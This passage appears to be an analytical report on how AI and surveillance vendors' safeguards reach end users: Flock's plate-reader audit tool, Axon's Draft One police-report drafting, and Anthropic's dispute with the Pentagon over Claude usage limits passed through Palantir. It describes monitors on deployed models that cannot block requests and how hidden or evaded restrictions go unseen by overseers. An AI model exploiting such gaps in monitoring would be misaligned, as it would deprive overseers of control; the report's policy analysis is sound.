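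David Ulevitch, an investor in Flock, called the problem "truly a nonissue" and credited the company with exposing officers who would otherwise not have been caught. Langley had similarly told Forbes in 2025 that it wasn't Flock's job "to police the police". He said that misuse was inevitable and that Flock's role was to provide the tools to catch it afterwards.

Those tools were optional. Agencies had been able to require case numbers since July 2025. In April 2026, Flock released Audit Assistance, an automatic monitor it had promised for the end of 2025. It alerts the department's administrator to suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night.

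On 13 August, about a week after the Post's report, Flock announced that it would make both compulsory. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, set out the main changes:

- All police customers must adopt Audit Assistance by the end of 2026.
- Every police search will need a case code by the same date. Officers can bypass this in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review.
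- The system will lock out a user whose searches look abnormal until an administrator has reviewed them.
- A city can choose which types of offence outside agencies may search its cameras for.
- Flock will keep plate data for seven days by default, down from 30.

The new default will affect only new customers, because existing customers keep their current period. Langley called those current periods "democratically approved", but some councils probably just accepted Flock's original 30-day default.

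Langley explained the delay in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). He had hoped that state and local lawmakers would make Flock's recommended features compulsory, but "they haven't". By August about a third of agencies had turned on Audit Assistance. That is respectable for a tool less than four months old, but departments with little interest in supervising their officers were probably the least likely to choose it.

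Between January and the announcement, more than 50 agencies or local governments cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or turned off their cameras, according to a tracker kept by the campaign group DeFlock and cited in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026).

### Savannah and the unknown share of misuse

Savannah, Georgia, had turned on Audit Assistance voluntarily. In August 2026 its police department fired six employees, four of them officers, after the software flagged their searches and an internal investigation followed. The department accused them of looking up friends and family and of letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) quotes the mayor, who wrote, "The safeguards worked." The Georgia Bureau of Investigation has opened a criminal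 inquiry.

Other departments in Georgia made similar discoveries. Albany fired five officers after alerts from the tool. DeKalb County suspended eight employees after an audit. Another audit found that a dispatch supervisor in Conyers had allegedly run more than 30 searches for private reasons between April and July. These cases are good evidence that reviewing searches exposes misuse that would otherwise continue. In Savannah and Albany, Flock's software prompted the review.

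They do not show how much misuse the software misses. The ACLU objects that without knowing how many officers abuse the system, nobody can tell whether Flock catches 95 per cent of them or 5 per cent. Flock has reported that departments identified more misuse after it introduced the tool, but that would be true at either figure. The company also keeps its criteria secret so that officers can't learn to avoid them. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the tool's accuracy.

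There is some reason to doubt the tool because, according to Croft, it looks for searches that are unusual for the agency. In a department where many officers look up friends, such searches are normal. An officer in Niceville, Florida, whom the city fired for 192 improper searches, claimed that "pretty much everybody" there misused the system. His chief replied that an audit had found only one offender. If the officer was right, a tool that compared him with his colleagues might not have flagged him. Infrequent misuse, such as checking on an ex-wife once a month, would be hard to spot in any department.

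Flock could answer the ACLU by letting an independent evaluator take a random sample of searches from several departments, compare each with its case file, and count how many of the unjustified searches the software had flagged. The mandatory case codes should make this much easier from January.

Somebody also has to act on the alerts. *Clocking Flock*, an article in the trade magazine *Security Management*, notes that many of the new features depend on customers to enforce them. In some towns the police chief is also the Flock administrator and would receive the alerts about his own searches. Langley hopes that mayors and city managers will take a closer interest.

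### Whether the software or the department matters more

Police misused databases long before Flock existed. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen "curiosity searches", because the FBI's criminal-records system had the same problem. Chuck Wexler, head of the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank, expects a proper balance between privacy and policing to come more from "department policy than company changes".

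The misuse cases largely support them. Flock instructed officers in its contract and training guides to run searches only for police work, and most departments already banned personal use of any police database. The officers who stalked their partners knew they were breaking the rules. Four of the Post's 50 cases involved other companies' plate readers. Departments could have caught many of these officers through monthly reviews of the search logs that Flock had always provided.

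But a department can only write a policy about settings it knows about. Mountain View had a stricter policy than state law required, and outside agencies still searched its cameras for 17 months. Wexler himself told the Post that many departments had not adopted strict guidelines for plate readers, because the technology had developed faster than policy. Where a department has no rule of its own, Flock's default is in effect the rule. A plate reader can also do more harm than most older databases, because Flock can show an officer where a woman drove last night, while a records check may only give him her address.

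Adams's point about foresight also counts against Flock. If anyone with policing experience could have predicted these searches, the company could have required a case number from the start. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project, which studies police technology, said there was "no reason" not to have designed the system that way. He would rather the law require case numbers than leave the decision to one company. Thirteen states already require police to audit their plate-reader searches, and at least eight treat misuse as a crime.

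The Institute for Justice wants judges, rather than Flock or the police, to approve searches in advance. Flock replies that it has neither the ability nor the responsibility to require warrants. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises departments and technology companies, warns that waiting for a warrant could delay officers responding to an active threat.

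## Axon Draft One: a language model sold to police through an intermediary

Draft One is software that writes the first version of a police report from body camera audio. Axon, the world's largest maker of police body cameras, launched it in April 2024. OpenAI built the language model that produces the text, so Axon is a reseller. Police also use the tool in sensitive cases. The Texas sheriff's office that searched Flock's cameras for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy used Draft One to help write up the incident, according to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*.

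A mistake in a police report can put someone in jail. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, writes in an article on FlaglerLive that more than 95 per cent of American criminal cases end in plea bargains. In many of those cases, nobody may ever compare the report with the recording.

### From the recording to the signed report

An officer who uses Draft One goes through these steps:

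1. The camera uploads its audio over the mobile network, and Axon's system turns it into a transcript. Axon promises a draft within five minutes of the end of an incident.
2. The officer enters the type of incident, how serious it was and whether there was an arrest, and can add spoken or typed notes.
3. The software sends the transcript to the language model with Axon's instructions, and the model writes a narrative.
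4. The draft contains blanks in square brackets. In a sample traffic stop in Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024), one blank asks for any safety advice the officer gave the driver.
5. The officer corrects the draft, fills in the blanks and signs a statement that the report is accurate. The officer then submits it to a supervisor or copies it into another records system.

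The model works only from the words, not the video, so officers get better drafts if they describe aloud what they see. Mike Collier, assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, thinks this has improved his officers' work, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). But if an officer calls out "he's reaching for something", the remark can end up in the draft even if the video doesn't support it.

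### Whose usage policy applies

Draft One uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to Axon's product page, which does not say which cloud service runs the model. Microsoft is Axon's cloud provider (Associated Press, 2024) and sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service, so Draft One probably runs there.

If Axon buys the model through Microsoft, Microsoft's code of conduct binds Axon. If Axon buys directly from OpenAI, it must follow OpenAI's usage policies, which now require approval for police use. Axon's contract in turn binds the police department, and the department's own policy binds the officer. A police chief who reads OpenAI's public rules can't tell from them whether Draft One has that approval or relies on an older contract.

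In early May 2024, about a week after Axon launched Draft One, Microsoft changed the Azure OpenAI code of conduct to bar the use of the service for facial recognition by or for police departments in the United States. It also barred police anywhere from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, including body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. TechCrunch reported that Microsoft's first wording had banned American police from using the service at all, and that the company then called this an error.

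The corrected rule did not affect Draft One, which does not analyse faces. The mistaken version might have ended the product, and few police departments would have known why, because their contracts are with Axon rather than Microsoft. A department could also ask Axon for a feature that Microsoft forbids without its officers or lawyers having seen the ban. Anthropic's policy had to reach the Pentagon through a similar intermediary, Palantir, which supplied Claude.

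### The safeguards and what agencies did with them

Axon offers four main safeguards against careless or secret use:

| Safeguard | Axon's default | What agencies chose |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks that the officer must fill in | On | No agency is known to have removed them |
| Absurd sentences inserted to catch careless readers | Off | Few seem to have wanted them |
| A notice in the report that AI helped write it | On | Palm Beach County, Lake Havasu City and Campbell used it; Frederick, Lafayette and Fort Collins turned it off |
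| A limit to minor incidents and charges | On | Palm Beach County allowed only incidents without a criminal charge; Lafayette allowed any case |

Axon says officers must fill in the blanks in a draft before they can copy or submit it. EFF found that officers can quickly delete the blanks instead. Axon told the police in Frederick, Colorado, that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers bypass its protections against submitting unread drafts.

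To test whether officers read its drafts, Draft One can insert absurd sentences, such as one mentioning a flying squirrel. ACLU (2024) describes this safeguard as optional, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, acknowledged that agencies had not received it well. Their reluctance is understandable, since a sentence that slipped through would embarrass the department in court. The test is also rather easy. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) reports that in Heber City, Utah, an AI report tool picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. The police noticed that error, but they might well have missed a plausible one, such as a wrong house number.

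The disclosure notice matters partly because it makes AI-written reports searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months by searching for "Draft One". The police in Lafayette, Indiana, who did not require the notice, told EFF they could not produce such a list. Some departments turned the notice off deliberately, as the journalist Tekendra Parmar reported for Mother Jones and discussed in Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025). Ferguson's article names Lafayette and Fort Collins, Colorado, among them.

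Axon recommends disclosure but lets its customers decide. In January 2026 its product page still carried praise from Lafayette's police chief and a Fort Collins sergeant. A customer could ignore the vendor's advice and still be featured in its marketing, as with Amazon's 99 per cent threshold.

### Drafts that Axon does not keep

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and on records from police agencies. Its main finding was that Draft One did not save the model's original draft. When the officer copied the text out and closed the window, the draft disappeared, and nothing showed which sentences the officer had written.

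Axon designed Draft One not to save its original drafts. At a recorded round table, its senior product manager for generative AI said the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers" and for prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version.

The comparison with a word processor is only partly fair, because Draft One writes text for the report. Without the original draft, a court can't tell whether a false statement came from the officer or the model, and an officer accused of lying can blame the software. A chief also can't measure how often officers correct the drafts. A defence lawyer can still check the final report against the recording, if the police have kept the recording and hand it over.

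Axon replied that the software keeps an audit trail, that the notice is on by default, and that new usage reports would help agencies, according to Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (2025). Axon separately told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that its safeguards made AI use "visible at every stage". But the audit trail EFF examined contained little detail. It recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting. To see who used the tool, an administrator had to open each officer's log one by one.

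Axon could see more about how Draft One was used than its customers could. In August 2024, a reporter asked Frederick's police for their AI-written reports. An Axon employee first told the department that the search would not "be graceful", because the company hadn't expected to need to make it easy. Axon then exported the list from its own internal records and later sent the department code to do the same.

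The new usage reports show how many drafts each officer generates and how many the officer submits or copies. Axon tells administrators they can use the reports "to drive adoption", "identify champions" and decide who needs help. An auditor could use the same figures to find an officer who relies on the software for everything, but they don't show whether that officer reads the drafts.

Vendors can have an interest in what police reports leave out. The ACLU recounted in August 2026 that a training slide from Vigilant, a licence-plate-reader company, recommended that officers leave its equipment out of reports whenever they could. Vigilant had to persuade officers to do this, whereas Axon's instructions to the model shape the first draft of every report written with Draft One. Nobody has shown that Axon uses these instructions to hide anything, but the missing drafts would make it harder to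 check.

### What Axon teaches and what it promises

Axon provides training partly within the software and partly through its online academy, according to its *Draft One Product Card*. In *Reporting Live*, a July 2024 interview with the trade publication Officer.com, the company listed officer training, draft quality and the product's safeguards as the three parts of its approach to responsible use. Axon also gives officers a screen showing the draft beside the video and transcript so they can check details.

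Departments add their own lessons. Palm Beach County uses slides to instruct officers that they must include the disclosure notice. Pasco police produced "A Dummies Guide to AI in Police Report Writing". In Manchester, New Hampshire, officers watched a 17-minute video with repeated instructions to verify the draft and remove anything false. It also included instructions to describe their actions aloud and give a spoken summary on camera.

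Axon promotes Draft One as a way to save time. It says on its product page that officers spend up to 40 per cent of their time writing reports and suggests that Draft One could halve this. At the launch, Axon quoted a tester who reported an 82 per cent saving. That figure came from the police in Fort Collins and was based on officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. Another officer, quoted on the product page, told Axon "You did the hardest part" and planned to spend the evening with family instead of writing reports.

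Careful checking uses up some of the time that Axon promises to save. The Associated Press followed an Oklahoma City sergeant whose camera had recorded a search for suspects lasting nearly an hour. He would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes on the report, so listening to the whole recording to verify the draft would have taken longer than writing it himself. He did not need to listen to it all because he had been at the scene and could skim the transcript, but an officer who expects to halve the work has a reason to skim quickly.

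Axon also profits when departments believe the promise. According to CUNY's *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025), the company's earliest package of Tasers, cameras and evidence storage cost $99 per user each month, while the top tier with the AI add-on, which includes Draft One, costs $549. Some police helped to sell Draft One. In an email obtained by EFF, a Frederick sergeant who gave demonstrations to other agencies described himself as "doing sales" for Axon.

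### The Manchester trial

Adams, Barter and colleagues tested the promised time saving in Manchester in *No Man's Hand* (2024). They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, and published their method before collecting data. The officers filed 755 reports. The department's computer system recorded when officers opened each report and sent it for review, so the result did not depend on anyone's impression of speed. Barter worked for the Manchester police, and the study received no funding.

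The main analysis found no statistically significant time saving, but this result alone is weak evidence either way. Reports took an estimated 30 minutes less with Draft One, with a margin of error of nearly 80 minutes in either direction, apparently because a few reports stayed open for a very long time.

A second analysis used the logarithm of the time, which reduces the influence of those few reports, and estimated a saving of about 2 per cent. The standard error implies a range from roughly 20 per cent faster to 20 per cent slower. Draft One may have helped a little, but the data do not fit a halving of report time, let alone an 82 per cent cut. The researchers also compared 6,084 reports from a full year, including some the same officers wrote before the trial, and again found no significant effect.

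Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many officers already used templates for common incidents, so filling in the blanks in Axon's drafts was not very different. Officers also had to enter details outside the narrative for every witness, suspect and piece of property, and Draft One did not do this for them.

The trial covered one department, whose officers were new to the tool and might have become faster with practice. It did not measure time saved later, for instance if supervisors sent back fewer reports. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, is now old, though Axon's product page still listed it in January 2026. A newer model might write better narratives, but officers would still have to do the data entry.

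### Evidence since the trial

The Manchester officers had a more favorable view of Draft One than the timestamps support. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) studied their opinions after the experiment, and officers and supervisors reported improvements in both time and quality, according to Daily Press. Editing a draft may be less tiring than starting with a blank page, which would be a real benefit, but not the one Axon advertises on its product page. Techdirt reports that Manchester dropped Draft One in 2024 even though most of its officers believed it was faster.

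Other departments disagree about whether Draft One saves time. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that it saved no time in a three-month trial in Anchorage, Alaska, and that the department did not keep it. Collier says it saves hours for Portage's police, and a sergeant in Heber City credits AI report-writing with saving him six to eight hours a week. Neither claim comes from a timed comparison, so they are no stronger than the Fort Collins estimate.

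Lafayette's officers had a worse experience with Form One, a separate Axon product that fills in names, addresses and other details on police forms. In 2026 emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quoted, officers complained that it got names and number plates wrong. One wrote that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool. Draft One does a different job, so the complaints don't support Techdirt's conclusion that it must be unreliable too. They suggest that Axon has not yet automated the data entry that limited the time saved in Manchester.

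In Axon's own study, 24 independent experts, including district attorneys, rated reports written with Draft One equal to officers' reports in completeness, neutrality and objectivity, and better in terminology and coherence. A later study asked 92 senior officers to judge AI-assisted and officer-written reports. The ACLU, which opposes the technology, interprets that study as showing that experienced managers found the AI-assisted reports less accurate and less useful. If both results hold, Draft One produces smoother prose without better evidence, and officers may be less inclined to check smooth prose. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily automation bias.

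### Prosecutors and state laws

Prosecutors have more power over police reports than Axon's settings do, because they can refuse to use the reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, announced that it would not accept any police narrative written with AI help, though it left open changing its position as the technology improves. This made Draft One useless to police there for criminal cases, whatever their contract allowed. In Michigan, Wayne County Prosecutor Kym Worthy warned police chiefs in 2026 that AI errors could jeopardise cases, and began drafting a policy for the county.

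Utah was the first state to require police to disclose that AI had helped write a report. Its law, SB 180, also makes the officer certify that the report is accurate, according to EFF. Draft One already includes steps that match both requirements, so a Utah department could comply largely by keeping Axon's default settings.

California went further with SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and, according to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, applies when AI drafts a narrative from body-camera or vehicle recordings or from an officer's dictation. Police must disclose the use of AI on every page and keep a record of who used it and which footage it drew on. They must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, though the draft does not count as the officer's statement.

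Police groups objected to the paperwork. The president of one group, the Peace Officers Research Association of California, said amendments had improved the bill, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. One department expected to make only a minor change, putting the notice on every page. Axon said it was committed to complying with the law.

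The duty to keep drafts was harder to reconcile with Draft One. EFF wrote that Axon would have to change the product, or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. Saving them is simple. Officers in Aurora, Colorado, already paste the draft into a Word document before editing it, a police spokesman told Westword, and a Californian department could tell its officers to do the same and save the file before making changes. But this relies on every officer remembering. In the month the law took effect, Axon still advertised on its product page a log that supported transparency "without storing the draft itself".

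Axon has since had a commercial reason to compare drafts with finished reports. Its undated *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes building a way for Draft One to learn each agency's preferred style, so that officers have fewer edits to make. Software that learns from officers' edits needs some access to the text before and after them, which would weaken any claim that keeping the original draft is impractical. However, Axon's stated reason for not keeping drafts was to spare its customers from having to disclose them. California law now requires agencies in the state to keep those drafts.

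## Claude at the Pentagon: a usage policy passed through Palantir

The US military used Anthropic's Claude models through other companies' platforms, including one made by the data-analysis company Palantir. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove two bans from its usage policy for this work. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. The dispute was mainly about who decides what the military may do with an AI model, but it also showed that Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone followed its policy.

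### Whose terms applied, and what Anthropic could see

Anthropic trained Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, to work with classified material that commercial Claude may refuse to handle. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials could get Claude through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* (Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Palantir's customers used the models to find patterns in large volumes of classified data.

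Language models usually make up only 10 to 20 per cent of an application that Palantir builds, people at the company told Albergotti. They can still be hard to remove. When the government later ordered Claude removed, Palantir had to replace it in Maven, its software for the Pentagon, and rebuild parts of the product, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026).

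The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the clearest account of the terms. The companies that ran the platforms agreed to a version of Anthropic's usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

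An analyst using Palantir's software had no contract with Anthropic, so Anthropic's usage policy reached that analyst only if Palantir and the Pentagon passed it on, much as Microsoft's rules have to reach police officers through Axon. The Pentagon apparently knew the terms and accepted them for some time. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that the Pentagon "did not object" when it began using Claude Gov. The Pentagon also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in place.

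Once Claude was running on a military system, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. The two bans were therefore only contractual. Anthropic could influence the model only before deployment, through training. The Pentagon and the cloud companies tested each new version before approving it.

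### The 2025 contract and the demand for "any lawful use"

In July 2025 Anthropic also won a two-year agreement directly with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, to help bring AI into the department's work. In September the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a platform that would offer AI models to Pentagon staff. According to Anthropic's brief, the Pentagon first insisted on permission for "all lawful uses" at that point. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

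On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), extended the demand to all contracts for AI services, instructing the department in a memorandum to put "any lawful use" into each one. Three days later he said in a speech that the military would not employ AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Anthropic's competitors were more flexible. By mid-February OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon's unclassified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. A senior official claimed that one of the three had also accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard. *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) identifies that company as xAI. But Claude was the only one of the four companies' models on the Pentagon's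 classified networks, and the official admitted that the others were "just behind" in specialised government uses, so Anthropic was the supplier the Pentagon would find hardest to replace.

### The Maduro raid and the disputed conversation

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials who monitored the raid had Claude on their screens, according to Albergotti, though he thinks it played no meaningful part. Soon afterwards, an Anthropic employee and a Palantir executive had a conversation that Palantir reported to the Pentagon. Accounts of it differ:

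| Source | What Anthropic's employee did | How others understood it |
|---|---|---|
| A senior administration official, to Axios | Contacted Palantir to ask whether Claude had been used in the raid | As a hint of disapproval, because people had been shot |
| A senior Defense Department official, to Albergotti | Discussed the raid during a regular check-in with Palantir | The Palantir executive sensed disapproval and worried that Anthropic might resist such uses |
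| The Hill, cited by Gioino | Contacted Palantir to question how Claude was used | The Palantir executive took it as disapproval |
| Under Secretary Emil Michael, in government documents | Questioned the propriety of the use to a software vendor | As grounds to doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running |
| Anthropic | Nothing beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters" | Called Albergotti's account "false"; later suggested a misunderstanding |

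The first four versions are probably not independent. They seem to come from one Palantir executive's impression, which the executive passed to the Pentagon and officials passed to reporters. Anthropic's denial does not entirely rule them out, since a question about how Claude performed in the raid could count as technical and still sound like disapproval. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself gave the court press reports saying it had raised concerns with Palantir, although a company can submit an article without vouching for everything in it.

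Nobody in the litigation seems to have thought the raid broke the policy. Michael called the use "clearly permitted" under the terms Palantir had accepted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company did not object. Gioino reports that Anthropic also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, a ban the raid would probably have breached, but the court order lists only lethal *autonomous* warfare. The government's documents don't identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. They also don't make clear whether the employee was asking about Claude's reliability, the law or morality.

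Albergotti traces the rupture to this conversation. The conversation clearly made matters worse, but the Pentagon had already been demanding "all lawful uses" for about three months before the raid.

### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare mainly because it did not believe the model could yet do this work reliably. An error could kill American troops or civilians. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based its limits on knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing military expertise.

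The objection to mass surveillance was more about the law. Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold many separate records about each person but never have had the staff to combine them for millions of people, which a model could do in an afternoon. If the law has such a gap, a promise to obey the law would not prevent this kind of surveillance.

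The Pentagon replied that the categories were too vague to work with. The senior official told Axios that both had a considerable grey area, and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He described this as Anthropic seeking an "approval role" in operations.

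Anthropic denies that it ever asked for such a role. The accounts may differ less than they seem to. An exception is more generous than a flat ban, and Anthropic could have meant it that way, but a commander who has to phone a software company during an operation is unlikely to see it that way.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

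Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even outside its defence work. The formal determination followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

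The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began removing Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had invoked two laws. The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or maliciously subvert a national-security system. Judge Rita Lin, in the Northern District of California, temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

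By then the government had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin found that this claim rested mainly on the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing before punishing it. She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

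Under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company was outweighed by concern about judges managing military technology during an active conflict.

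On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views.

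On technical access, the majority argues that Anthropic can't change a deployed model, but the Pentagon will want newer ones, and Anthropic decides how to train them. This is true, though it applies to every AI company. The Pentagon also tests new versions before using them, so it would have a good chance of noticing if one began refusing ordinary military work. A rarely triggered or deliberately hidden restriction would be harder to find.

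Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation.

The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed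 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the designation remains in force unless it has acted since.

### How OpenAI's agreement differed

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Wikipedia's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute* describes the deal as rushed, reached hours before the United States went to war with Iran, and lacking the constraints that Anthropic had sought. OpenAI relied on contract wording, technical safeguards and its own security-cleared staff working with the customer.

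On paper, this addresses the main weakness of Anthropic's arrangement. A filter that OpenAI controls could stop a request, which a clause in Palantir's contract could not do. Staff who work alongside the users may also hear about a doubtful project before it starts. However, the value of both safeguards depends on which uses the contract lets OpenAI object to. If it permits every lawful use, an OpenAI engineer who dislikes a lawful surveillance project can complain but can't cite a clause against it.

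In an internal memorandum that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He knows the technology well, but he was writing about a rival on the day it took over his customer, so his verdict needs better support than the memorandum.

Anthropic's arrangement is unusually well documented because it ended in court. Judging how OpenAI's agreement works in practice would require knowing how many requests the safeguards have stopped and whether the staff with security clearances have ever challenged a use. OpenAI's policy change of November 2026 probably did not affect the agreement, because it left older contracts unchanged.

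There is also a tension in the Pentagon's position. It feared that Anthropic might stop Claude from working during an operation, though Anthropic had no technical means of doing so. If OpenAI's safeguards can block requests in real time, they come closer to the "operational veto" that Michael accused Anthropic of wanting. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or the safeguards may be too weak to interfere with its operations.

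### Whether a supplier may set conditions

The case for the Pentagon starts from democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argues that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, similarly believes the government will not let AI companies dictate terms of use to it, according to Fortune (2026).

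Albergotti reports that military planners worry about building an operation around Palantir's software and discovering halfway through that a supplier further up the chain forbids that use. He compares Anthropic unfavourably with a fighter jet maker, which may warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but doesn't ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it.

The comparison works fairly well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's concern was largely that the product would fail. It works less well for surveillance, because Anthropic was also concerned that Claude might be effective at it, and a warning label doesn't protect the people being watched.

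Anthropic argues that a company may decide what it sells and on what conditions. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company also points out that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly instead of arguing in public. If the government can punish a supplier for refusing a term, every supplier's agreement becomes less voluntary. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

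Both sides accept that the Pentagon may refuse to buy a restricted model, and Lin and Henderson did not suggest otherwise. They disagree over what the government may do after a supplier refuses its terms. Cancelling the $200 million agreement would have protected the Pentagon's freedom to decide how it fights. Forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic added little to that freedom and looks much more like punishment. A subcontractor's use of Claude on a defence project is a harder case, because the Pentagon has a fair interest in knowing that no hidden condition will emerge later.

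It is also unclear how much the two bans hindered the military. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no operation they had obstructed. Karp said there was "never a sense" that the products would be used for domestic surveillance (Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’*). If both were right, the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over the principle of a rule that nobody had yet wanted to break.

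### How Anthropic could have learned of a breach

If an intelligence unit had used Claude inside Palantir's software to build profiles of a million Americans, Anthropic would have had to hear about it from someone else, because the company didn't see the prompts or the risk scores.

Palantir is the obvious candidate because it was in regular contact with both sides, but it had little reason to report its own customer. Its Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies were potentially worth more than $1 billion, and Albergotti writes that it declines on principle to control how the government uses its technology. Secrecy rules might also have prevented its staff from describing a classified project. In the one documented case, a Palantir executive instead told the Pentagon about Anthropic's question.

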